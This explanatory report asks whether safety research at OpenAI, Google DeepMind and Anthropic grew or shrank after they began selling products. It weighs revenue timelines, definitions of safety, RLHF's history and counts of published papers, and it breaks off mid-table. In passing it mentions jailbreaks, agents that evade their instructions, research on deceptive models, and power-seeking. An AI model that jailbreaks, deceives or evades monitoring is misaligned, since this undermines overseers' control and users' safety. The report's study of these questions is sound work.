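# Measuring whether frontier lab safety research grew or shrank after commercialization

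## The laboratories, the dates and the dispute

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic build and sell some of the world's most capable AI systems. All three started as research organisations without products, and all three employ people to study how advanced AI might go wrong and how to prevent it. Critics, including some former employees, say this safety work suffered after the companies began selling products. The companies say they take it as seriously as ever and do more of it. The dispute combines the questions of how much safety research the companies do, what share of their effort it takes up, and whether selling products changed either.

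A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, which can each do many tasks, such as writing, programming, translating and answering questions. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are all frontier labs, and the first three have the longest records of safety research to examine.

AI safety research, in its narrow sense, is technical work meant to prevent large-scale accidents or misuse of advanced AI. A researcher might test whether a model will help someone design a biological weapon, or study how to train a model to do what its users intend. Much of this work is called alignment, which WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) describes as the idea that AI should be harmless and act in keeping with human values and intent. In its broader sense, AI safety research also covers bias, privacy and everyday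 reliability.

Commercialization is a laboratory's shift toward earning revenue from products. The three companies made this shift in different ways and at different speeds.

### Three routes to the market

OpenAI took money from donors first, then from investors, then from customers.

| Date | OpenAI | What changed commercially |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Founding as a nonprofit | Donors pay for the research |
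| 2019 | Capped-profit arm | Investors can put money in, with a ceiling on what they earn back |
| 2020 | Paid API | Software developers pay to use OpenAI's models inside their own programs |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI has a product for the general public |
| 2025 | Restructuring | The for-profit arm becomes a public benefit corporation |

An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

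Google owned and funded DeepMind for nine years while the laboratory ran largely as a research institute and had little to do with selling AI models. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind and Google Brain, its in-house AI group, into the division that builds the company's main AI models.

| Date | DeepMind | What changed commercially |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Founding in London | Private investors pay for the research |
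| 2014 | Purchase by Google | A large technology company pays for the research |
| 2023 | Merger with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind | Research and the building of Google's flagship models share one division |

Anthropic is the youngest of the three and moved fastest. According to a company history in Financial Express, it raised $124 million in May 2021 and $580 million in April 2022, when it had around 40 people, one office in San Francisco and no product. It released Claude, its AI assistant, in March 2023. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent American regulators a draft of the paperwork for a public share sale. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion.

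| Date | Anthropic | What changed commercially |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Founding by former OpenAI researchers | Investors pay for the research |
| March 2023 | Claude | Anthropic has a product |
| May 2025 | General release of Claude Code, a programming tool | Anthropic sells a tool for software development |
| October 2026 | Public filing for a share sale | Anthropic opens its accounts to outside investors |
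| November 2026 | Nasdaq listing | Anyone can buy shares |

Investors who expect a return, paying customers and a parent company with a search business all put some commercial pressure on a laboratory. The three laboratories came under these pressures in different orders, so none of these events alone marks the moment of commercialization.

### How commercial, and when

Revenue gives a better sense of the change than any date. Anthropic's is the best documented because companies must file their accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission to sell shares to the American public. The figures below for 2023 to mid-2026 come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, and TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* gives matching totals for 2025 and the first half of 2026. The third-quarter figure comes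 from an amended filing of 2 November, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | first year of Claude |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9.4 times 2023 |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 11.9 times 2024 |
| January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | 14 times the same months of 2025 |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 1.5 times the previous quarter |

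In total, Anthropic took in about $38 billion between the start of 2023 and the end of September 2026. About 87% of that came in the last nine months, and about 1% came in 2023 and 2024, when Anthropic was already a product company selling Claude. A comparison that labels everything after March 2023 "commercial" therefore treats Anthropic with $41 million in yearly sales the same as Anthropic when it makes more than that in a few hours. Nearly all the safety research Anthropic published up to the end of 2025 also predates the bulk of its commercial growth. If heavy commerce crowds out safety research, or pays for more of it, the effect may have had little time to appear in the record.

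Anthropic's growth has since slowed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the company had returned to an operating loss after a profitable second quarter. Revenue is an incomplete measure of commercial pressure, because the pressure to sell can be strongest when sales are disappointing. Revenue also leaves out spending commitments, and Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $895 billion, almost all of it on computing.

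OpenAI is still a private company, and its figures are less certain. The press mostly reports its run rate, or annualized revenue, which projects recent business over a full year. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, Wall Street Journal reporters describe OpenAI's version as revenue from active subscriptions plus a yearly projection of recent product usage. By that measure, OpenAI's revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier.

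In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's run rate about $20 billion below the figure then in circulation. The Reuters account in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* also reports that OpenAI had earlier signalled a higher number to investors. Actual revenue for July to September was $10 billion, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Four such quarters make $40 billion, well short of the run rate of nearly $50 billion, partly because a run rate taken at the end of a fast-growing quarter extrapolates from its best weeks. The Straits Times also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue differently, so the gap between Anthropic's $17 billion and OpenAI's $10 billion for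 the same quarter is only approximate.

Even so, OpenAI's revenue is clearly rising. In the third quarter it was nearly three times what it had been a year earlier, and the company has begun to earn money from advertising in ChatGPT as well as from subscriptions and business customers. Google DeepMind has no comparable revenue series, because its models go into Google's search engine, phones and cloud services, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, does not report what share of those sales comes from the laboratory's work.

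### Where "before" ends

Anyone comparing safety research before and after commercialization has to choose a year when commercialization began. The obvious candidates are 2019, 2022 and 2023, which give very different periods to compare.

| Dividing line | OpenAI "before" | DeepMind "before" | Anthropic "before" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: OpenAI's capped-profit arm | A little over three years as a nonprofit | About nine years, five of them under Google | None; the company did not exist |
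| November 2022: ChatGPT | Seven years, with more than two of selling through the API | About twelve years | Less than two years |
| Spring 2023: Claude and the Google merger | The same, plus ChatGPT's first months | About thirteen years, all of DeepMind's separate existence | About two years |

A 2019 cutoff suits only OpenAI. It isolates the years when the organisation had neither investors nor customers, but the "before" period then covers OpenAI only when it was small and young, and Anthropic has no "before" period. A 2022 cutoff marks the arrival of a mass-market product but counts OpenAI's paid API as pre-commercial. A 2023 cutoff fits Anthropic and Google DeepMind better, but by then ChatGPT had already set off a race among all three laboratories.

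The choice of dividing date affects how the departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI is counted. According to WGCU, they left because they worried that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely. If their departure reduced the amount of safety research at OpenAI, a dividing line at 2019 places the loss in the commercial period, where it looks like a possible consequence of commercialization. A line at November 2022 places the same loss in the "before" period, where it lowers the starting level and makes any later growth at OpenAI look larger. Much of the research continued at Anthropic, so what looks like a decline when only OpenAI's output is counted turns out to be a move between companies when all three are included.

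### The charge and the reply

The best-known statement of the critics' case came from Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, who resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that in recent years OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, also quote him as saying he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time. Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems more capable than people. Sutskever announced his departure a few days before Leike's. On the day Leike posted his criticism, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into broader research efforts.

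Leike's words deserve weight because he was in an excellent position to know, but people often read them too broadly. He spoke of culture and processes, meaning how a company decides what to release and who gets listened to. A company can let those slide while its safety researchers go on publishing as much as before. Not everyone who left saw the situation the same way. Sutskever wrote in his farewell message that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) that was "both safe and beneficial".

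The laboratories reply that their safety work is large, growing and spread across many teams, so the fate of one named group is a poor guide to the whole. On this view, ending the Superalignment team only relocated safety work, and researchers can do more for a model's safety when they sit beside the people building it than when they work in a separate unit. The reply is plausible, but it is also convenient for the laboratories, because once safety work has spread through a company, outsiders have no team to count and the company has wide freedom to decide which employees' work to classify as safety work.

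Anthropic goes further and presents safety as the reason for the business. Its prospectus, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, claims a "different approach from that of a typical company". As a public benefit corporation, it has bound itself to weigh the long-term good of humanity against its stockholders' returns. It can also point to its decision in April 2026 to limit sales of its Mythos Preview model, initially to selected organisations, because of what the model could do in cyberattacks and cyberdefence.

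The Los Angeles Times' sceptical commentary *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses of the capitalised term "Company Purpose" in the 318-page prospectus and noted Anthropic's admission that it cannot assure investors it will achieve that purpose. Such disclaimers are routine in a prospectus, so the admission proves little. The declared purpose also proves little, because a company can hold to it sincerely and still devote a shrinking share of its staff and computing power to safety.

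Much of the disagreement arises because Leike's complaint is about the priority given to safety research, while the laboratories respond by pointing to how much of it they do. Anthropic grew from around 40 people in April 2022 to approximately 5,300 in September 2026. In a company growing that fast, safety research can expand many times over and still become a lower priority.

Nobody can observe research effort directly, so a researcher who wants more than testimony needs a proxy for safety research, something countable such as papers, staff or computing time. To show that commercialization caused a change, the researcher also needs a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of how much safety research there would have been without it. That estimate is unusually hard to make for Anthropic. The company raised $704 million in its first two funding rounds, before Claude went on sale, and nobody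 knows how long investors would have kept funding a laboratory that had nothing to sell.

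## What counts as safety research, and what it means for it to grow

Anyone counting safety papers or safety staff has to decide which work to include. The narrow sense of safety research covers only large-scale accidents and misuse. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) uses a definition close to this. The broad sense also covers bias, privacy, reliability, product safeguards and the study of harms in use. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the broad sense that also includes policy research.

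A count of safety research can more than double if it includes papers on ethics as well as those purely on safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the proceedings of twelve AI conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They used keywords to label 2,874 as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics (fairness, accountability and similar subjects) and 609 as a mixture. These papers come from the whole field, and the mix at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic may be different.

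In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad sense on principle. They count a project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and using AI. They observe that many safety researchers would agree if asked, yet in practice treat work on bias or privacy as marginal and keep the word "safety" for catastrophes that future systems might cause. They consider this habit arbitrary and think efforts to reduce harm should compete on their merits.

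That is a good argument about what the field should study, but it doesn't settle what to count in the dispute over the laboratories. A rise in privacy research at OpenAI, for example, would not answer Leike's complaint. The narrow definition fits the critics' charge, while the broad one fits a company's claim about everything it does to make its products safe. Researchers can measure growth with either definition, provided they use the same one at both dates. Otherwise, a company could raise its count of safety staff by relabeling its reliability engineers, without doing any more safety research.

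### Human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most awkward case, because it began as safety research and became the training method behind ChatGPT.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, rewarding it for behaviour that earns a high score. The score is easy to define for a video game but hard to define for a task like cleaning a table, and a badly defined score teaches the system to pursue something its designers never wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint paper by OpenAI and DeepMind researchers, gave this worry about misaligned objectives as a reason for the work.

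Christiano and colleagues solved this by learning the score from people's judgements. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A separate program, called a reward model, learned to score clips so that the scores predicted those choices. If two clips have scores of a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The main system was then trained to earn high scores from the reward model, so people had to judge less than 1% of what it did. With about an hour of human feedback, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had written a score.

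Five years later, OpenAI's alignment team applied the method to GPT-3, a language model available through the company's API. As Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe it, the work had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
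3. The language model practised giving answers that the reward model scored highly.

Most of the prompts came from people using OpenAI's API. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3, even when InstructGPT was less than a hundredth of the size. On tasks where the answer should have stuck to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful, but was not significantly better on bias. In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) said it had trained the chatbot with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection.

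InstructGPT can reasonably count as safety research. An alignment team built it to follow its users' intentions, and it reduced some harms. It was also a better product, and people preferred it largely because it did what they asked.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter standard, under which research counts as safety only if its goals are measurably separate from making models more capable in general. They combined twelve capability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely rankings by that score matched rankings on various safety tests. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which test whether people like a model's answers, correlated with the capability score at 78.7% and 62.1%. Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the preference tests were much like capability tests.

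These correlations are a good reason not to treat a higher preference score as progress on safety. They are a weaker reason to exclude all research on human feedback, because they describe models' test results and not what researchers learned by building the models. A workable rule is to count research on supervising models whose answers people cannot reliably check as safety research in the narrow sense, training a chatbot to be less toxic as safety research in the broad sense, and training it to write better marketing copy as neither.

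The number of safety papers depends heavily on where one draws the line between safety and capabilities research, and Delaney and colleagues say there is "no clear boundary" between the two. Of the 80 safety papers they collected from the three laboratories for January 2022 to July 2024, 31 were about improving human feedback. Excluding all 31 would cut the total by 39%, to 49. That is an upper limit, since the 31 include work on harder problems, such as having two AI systems argue so that a person can judge an answer too difficult to check alone.

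### Filters, monitors, tests and legal duties

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak classifier is a separate program that screens prompts or answers to catch these attempts. Research on a classifier that blocks instructions for a biological weapon counts as safety research in the narrow sense, while research on one that blocks insults counts only in the broad sense. Both are arguably security research. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) includes a description of safety as preventing "unintentional harm to life or critical systems", which would exclude defences against people who intend harm. Including classifiers would barely change a count of papers, because Strauss and colleagues found only four on moderation and filtering among 1,178 on safety and reliability. It could raise a count of staff much more, because a product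 with many users needs many people to build and maintain its filters.

A company may monitor its own agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions, such as writing and running code, with little human supervision. Watching for agents that evade their instructions addresses a central worry of narrow-sense safety, but not all of this work is research. Designing a monitor and testing whether an agent can avoid detection are research, while running the monitor every day is closer to routine security work. Delaney and colleagues found no papers from the three laboratories on controlling models that might not behave as intended, so this category adds nothing to a paper count for the years they covered. If a laboratory counted daily monitoring as research, its totals for safety research staff and computing would rise with the number of agents it used.

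Cyber-capability tests check whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They count as safety research in the narrow sense when a company uses the results to help decide who may use a model, as Anthropic plausibly did when it limited sales of Mythos Preview. The company also learns from the same results how good its model is at a skill that customers will pay for. Inventing a new test is research, but running an old one on each new model is routine, so a laboratory that counts every run will appear to do more safety research whenever it releases more models.

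Bias research counts as safety research only in the broad sense. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) classifies fairness as a "non-safety" issue, though one that could later matter for preventing human extinction. Including bias research raises a laboratory's total but may make that total grow more slowly than the narrow one. Strauss and colleagues report that companies focused less on bias as their work on alignment and testing increased.

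Research done to meet a legal duty is easier to classify by its content than by its motive. A test for weapons knowledge falls within the narrow sense whether a company chose to run it or a regulator demanded it, and a compulsory privacy study falls within the broad sense. Motives can also overlap. Delaney and colleagues note that the techniques needed to comply with proposed rules on explaining AI decisions in important settings could also help prevent accidents. Including legally required research makes the total jump when a law takes effect, even if the company's own priorities have not changed. Researchers should include it when measuring how much safety research exists, but count it separately when estimating what the company would do by choice.

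As a company sells more, it needs more filters, monitors and release tests, and many of its legal duties grow too. A count that includes this work will tend to rise with commercialization almost automatically, but a count limited to new narrow-sense research will miss protective work that matters to users. It is safest to report both totals side by side.

### Four meanings of growth

People who agree on a definition can still disagree about whether safety research grew, because they may mean its level, its share, its ratio to capability research or its adequacy.

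The level is the absolute amount of safety research, measured for example by the number of safety researchers. The share is safety research as a fraction of everything the laboratory does, including sales and legal work. The ratio compares safety research only with capability research, which is work to make models more powerful. Adequacy is whether there is enough safety research for the danger the models pose.

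Level and share are linked by simple arithmetic:

share after ÷ share before = growth of safety ÷ growth of the total

Here "growth" means the later amount divided by the earlier one, so safety research's share rises only if it grows faster than the total. A hypothetical laboratory shows how much the measures can differ.

| Invented laboratory | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
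| Safety researchers | 15 | 200 | 13.3 |
| Capability researchers | 60 | 800 | 13.3 |
| All other staff | 25 | 2,000 | 80 |
| Total staff | 100 | 3,000 | 30 |
| Safety share of total staff | 15% | 6.7% | 0.44 |
| Safety researchers per capability researcher | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

The laboratory's safety staff grew 13-fold while safety's share of the staff fell by more than half, so a company spokesman and a departing researcher can truthfully give opposite accounts of whether safety research grew. The laboratory would have needed 450 safety researchers, not 200, to keep the share at 15%.

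Safety research kept pace with capability research, and the whole fall in share came from hiring people who do no research of either kind. We can see this from the ratio of safety to capability researchers, but not from the level or share alone. If everyone outside the safety team had been a capability researcher at both dates, the level and share would be the same, but the ratio would have fallen from 0.18 to 0.07.

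The ratio is also the most sensitive to the boundary problems above. Suppose 50 of the 200 safety researchers work on human feedback, and a sceptic reclassifies them as capability researchers. The level and the share both drop by a quarter, to 150 and 5% respectively. The ratio drops by more, from 0.25 to about 0.18, because the 50 are both subtracted from the safety count and added to the capability count.

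### Which measure to use

The level is the right measure of how much knowledge a laboratory produces, and therefore of whether commercialization gave the world more safety research. A method for detecting deception in a model is just as useful to other researchers whether its inventors work in a company of 100 people or 3,000.

Safety's share is the right measure of a company's priorities, so it comes closest to Leike's complaint about safety taking a back seat. But almost any laboratory that starts selling a product will hire salespeople and support staff, and safety's share of the payroll will then fall even if the researchers' work stays the same. The ratio of safety research to capability research is a fairer guide to priorities within research.

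Danger depends on whether safety research is adequate, and no head count can establish that. If the invented laboratory's models went from writing clumsy essays to breaking into computer networks, 200 safety researchers might be too few where 15 had been plenty. If somebody found an easy and reliable fix, 15 might be enough again. The laboratory could also borrow the fix from a university or a competitor, in which case its own level of safety research would be a poor guide to how safe its models were.

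Adequacy also depends on which risks the research addresses. Delaney and colleagues found no papers from the three laboratories on risks from AI systems interacting with one another, so total research can grow while a particular danger goes unstudied. Good test results on today's models also may not mean that a laboratory is prepared for its next one. *ARCHES* warns that techniques which work on present systems but fail on more powerful ones could create "a false sense of security".

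### Quality, originality and citations

None of the four measures captures how good or original the research is. Level, share and ratio weight all papers or researchers equally. The 2017 paper on human preferences, which had six authors, counts the same as a later paper that makes a small adjustment to its method. A laboratory could improve all three figures by hiring people to produce minor refinements. Adequacy depends partly on quality, since a poor safeguard may not work, but it does not depend on originality, because a laboratory can be well protected using only ideas it took from others.

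Citations partly fill the gap because they show that other researchers noticed a paper and perhaps built on it, which a paper count cannot show. But people cite papers for many reasons, and Roytburg and Miller chose to study co-authorship partly because citations are a noisy signal of how a field has received an idea. Citations also take years to build up, which puts papers from a laboratory's most recent and most commercial period at a disadvantage. They also do not reliably credit the originator. Strauss and colleagues caution that academics often establish the basic concepts that companies later apply and refine.

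Citation totals can be badly misleading. Strauss and colleagues credit OpenAI with 17,709 citations for all its generative AI research from January 2020 to March 2025, but they note that the InstructGPT paper, which has about 13,000 citations, seems to be missing from their data. Including it would raise OpenAI's total by 73%. Whether those citations count toward safety research depends on how one classifies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method the paper uses. Citations are more useful for comparing papers of the same age on the same subject. Someone who knows the field has to read the papers to judge their originality.

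## Counting safety publications

Papers are the easiest part of safety research for outsiders to count, because labs post them online with authors' names and dates. The results so far are mixed. By one count, Anthropic published nearly three times as many safety papers in 2025 as in 2023, while by another, safety made up a shrinking share of its research posts. Both can be true, because the number of safety papers can rise while their share of all research falls. Neither count helps much with the years before commercialization, when records are thinnest.

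### How many papers

To find their 80 papers, which date from January 2022 to July 2024, Delaney and colleagues went through the three companies' websites by hand. They also searched arXiv, a public server where AI researchers post papers, for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author who worked at one of the companies. They then read titles and abstracts, and sometimes whole papers, to decide which papers to include.

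The collection is known to be incomplete. The first version left out relevant papers because of an error in the researchers' code, and they issued a correction in September 2024. The corrected text still gives the number of interpretability papers as 19 in one place and 17 in another. The search also misses any paper with no safety term in its title and no link from its company's website. When Delaney and colleagues discussed the study online, a reader told them that it had missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability research from the period. They accepted the limitation but declined to add the papers, because that would have treated the companies inconsistently. They also relied on each company's own definition of a paper, so they counted a set of research updates that Anthropic's website labels as one. The missing DeepMind papers and the reliance on company labels both raise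 Anthropic's total relative to Google DeepMind's.

A single total for 31 months can't show whether output was rising or falling. The best source for that is a list of papers started by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the companies' safety practices in a project called AI Lab Watch. He collected papers up to July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, extended the list to the end of May 2026. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the yearly totals. They cover research that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI, which is close to the narrow sense of safety research. They leave out capability research, papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the documents companies publish to describe each new model.

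| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 2 | 13 | 22 |
| 2024 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 34 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
| January to May 2026 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 20 |

The three laboratories together published 73% more of these papers in 2025 than in 2023, and Anthropic accounted for most of the increase. OpenAI rose from 2 papers to 12 and then fell to 9, while Google DeepMind fell from 13 to 9. If all three kept up their pace from early 2026, they would publish 48 papers in the full year, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind would both exceed their 2025 totals. That upturn is uncertain because new compilers took over the list in July 2025 and may include papers that Stein-Perlman would have left out. The numbers are also so small that a few borderline papers could reverse a company's trend.

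OpenAI published the most safety papers, 12, in 2024, the year Leike resigned and the company dissolved the Superalignment team. Papers come out months after the research, so some of the 12 probably report work from before the breakup, and any resulting decline would appear later. The drop to 9 in 2025 is consistent with a delayed decline, but a difference of three papers is weak evidence for one.

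Anthropic's revenue grew more than a hundredfold between 2023 and 2025, while its safety papers nearly tripled. Rapid commercial growth didn't prevent the company from publishing more safety research, but it is harder to tell whether that growth funded the increase. Safety research was also growing quickly worldwide, with an especially big jump in 2023, according to *Still a drop in the bucket*, an update from the Emerging Technology Observatory.

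Stein-Perlman's *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* mostly ignores collaborations with outside researchers. He thought a smaller laboratory deserved more credit for the same amount of research, but did not adjust for size because he found it too hard to measure. He had planned to ask safety researchers to score every paper for quality, but shelved the idea largely because he expected trouble finding scorers.

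### Safety as a share of publications

Strauss and colleagues collected both safety papers and other AI papers, so their data can show what share of the research was about safety. They covered research on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) from January 2020 to March 2025. Their corporate group contained the three laboratories, Meta and Microsoft, and their academic group contained six American universities. They classed 1,178 of the 9,439 papers as research on safety and reliability.

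Many of these papers have authors at several institutions, so crediting each institution with a whole paper would count the same work more than once. Strauss and colleagues therefore used fractional authorship, which divides the credit for a paper equally among its authors. Suppose a paper has four authors, two at OpenAI, one at Stanford and one at a university outside the study. OpenAI gets half a paper, Stanford gets a quarter, and the last quarter is not counted. With two papers like this and one written entirely at OpenAI, the company's total would be 2, compared with 3 if every paper counted in full.

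The adjustment cuts the number of corporate safety papers from 383 to 255 and the number of academic ones from 795 to 438. The corporate count falls less because more of those papers' authors work at the companies in the study. After the adjustment, Strauss and colleagues find that safety papers make up 16% of corporate papers and 12% of academic papers.

The table of adjusted totals lists 1,272 corporate papers under "All Generative AI", but that row seems to exclude the 255 safety papers. Adding them gives 1,527, which matches the corporate total elsewhere in the study and makes the safety share just under 17%. Dividing by 1,272 would wrongly give 20%.

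So the companies in the study gave safety a somewhat larger share of their published research than the universities did. This is weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, which account for only 126 of the 1,527 papers. Google accounts for 969, and Strauss and colleagues combined all of Google with DeepMind, so the 16% mostly reflects Google's research, including work by many people who were never at DeepMind.

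The data for the two smaller laboratories are also patchy. The researchers took most of their papers from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, which contained no Anthropic papers. They filled the gap by collecting research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites and reusing part of Delaney and colleagues' collection, so the two studies are not independent checks on each other. The apparent absence of the InstructGPT paper barely affects the count, but a dataset that can miss one of OpenAI's most famous papers can easily miss obscure ones.

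The count probably also excludes more of DeepMind's older safety research than its recent work. The researchers included a paper from OpenAlex only if its title or abstract mentioned a term such as "language model" or "transformer", but they treated everything on OpenAI's and Anthropic's research pages as generative AI. A safety paper about simulated robots would therefore count if OpenAI posted it on its website, but not if DeepMind published it. Robots and game-playing programs were much more common subjects before language models became the main focus of research.

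Strauss and colleagues identified safety papers with a keyword search, then checked the results with an OpenAI language model. The keywords included general words such as "control", "testing" and "evaluation", so the final total depends heavily on how the model classified the papers. The study refers to the model by three different names, which makes the classification hard to repeat.

Strauss and colleagues' single percentage also covers more than five years. The yearly figures in their appendix count all generative AI papers and don't separate out safety. These figures fell between 2023 and 2024 at several institutions, most sharply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues suggest that Google may have held papers back for competitive reasons, but output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no chatbots to protect from competitors. Incomplete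 records for 2024 may explain part of the decline.

### Shares at each laboratory

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), an analysis on the website fi-le.net, tracks the share of each laboratory's research devoted to safety over time. It uses 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025), and 233 papers from DeepMind's online index, which starts only in 2023.

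Gemini Flash 3, a Google language model, estimated from each title the chances that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded the safety estimate to a yes or a no, so a title with a 60% chance counted as safety and one with a 40% chance didn't. They then fitted a curve to the results for each company. The share of safety work rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic.

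The author thinks the analysis's biggest fault is that it counts every item equally, even though items mean different things at different companies. A post on a company's front page differs from an entry in an index of papers, and OpenAI seems to have a higher bar for publishing a post than Anthropic does. OpenAI's curve is also based on only about six posts a year, so misreading a few titles could change its shape.

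Anthropic's decline is the most surprising result and perhaps the least reliable. The author suggests that people working on products such as Claude Code may have started posting more, while the share of effort going to safety stayed the same. Anthropic also runs a separate alignment research blog, and many of its posts never appear on the main research page. Omitting them would exaggerate the decline if that blog published more over time.

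Even with perfect data, safety's share of publications is a poor guide to priorities, because companies choose which research to release. For example, a laboratory that publishes 10 safety papers and 40 others in a year has a safety share of 20%. If it does the same research the next year but withholds 25 of the other papers to protect its products, it publishes 10 safety papers out of 25, and safety's share doubles to 40%.

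Safety papers rose slightly as a share of DeepMind's publications, even though the Future of Life Institute's count of them fell from 13 in 2023 to 9 in 2025. DeepMind may have cut back its other publications faster. Anthropic published more safety papers, but they made up a smaller share of its publications.

### What the papers are about

The subjects of the papers may have changed more than the number of papers. Delaney and colleagues sorted the 80 papers into nine categories and listed two more categories in which they found no papers.

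| Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: better ways to train models on people's judgements | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability: translating a model's internal numbers into ideas people can understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness: keeping models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations: testing for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | 11% |
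| Power-seeking: whether models try to gain resources or influence | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty: getting models to report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design: building systems that are safe from the start | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning: removing a model's ability to do dangerous tasks | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms: deliberately creating small examples of bad behaviour to study | 1 | 1% |
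| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
| Control of models that may not behave as intended | 0 | 0% |

Human feedback and interpretability together make up 50 of the 80 papers. The count stopped in July 2024, so the single paper on model organisms does not indicate later interest in the topic. The count also understates the variety of the research, because Delaney and colleagues gave each paper one category even when it fitted several.

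Strauss and colleagues traced the companies' shift from bias research toward alignment and testing by comparing two periods, 2020 to 2022 and 2023 to March 2025. The first period lasted 36 months and the second 27, so a subject with the same number of papers in both appeared a third more often per month in the second. The raw totals therefore understate the growth in alignment and testing and exaggerate the decline in bias research.

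Most of the growing subjects concern models before their release. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to check the papers on testing and found that only about 15% to 35% dealt substantially with systems already in use. A separate keyword search covered medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and other areas where deployed AI might do harm. These subjects appeared in 4% of corporate papers (67) and 6% of academic papers (217). Only six of the corporate papers concerned behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion, and none dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

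Accuracy was an exception. Companies published 24 papers on hallucinations, coding errors and similar failures, compared with 28 from universities that published more than twice as many papers overall. This fits the idea that commerce steers research toward problems that bother paying customers, such as chatbots making things up, although a keyword search of titles and abstracts will miss papers that use other words.

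Strauss and colleagues see the concentration on pre-release work as a worrying shift. It narrows safety research as broadly defined, though much of it counts as growth under the narrow definition. Research on deceptive models and tests for dangerous abilities are close to the centre of what critics such as Leike wanted the laboratories to do. A company could therefore respond to commercial pressure by neglecting harms to its current users while increasing its work on catastrophic risks, and whether its safety research had grown or shrunk would depend on the definition used.

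### Why the counts don't form one series

The older studies and the newer list use different methods, so combining the studies for the early years with the list for the later ones would not give a reliable trend.

| | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues | *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
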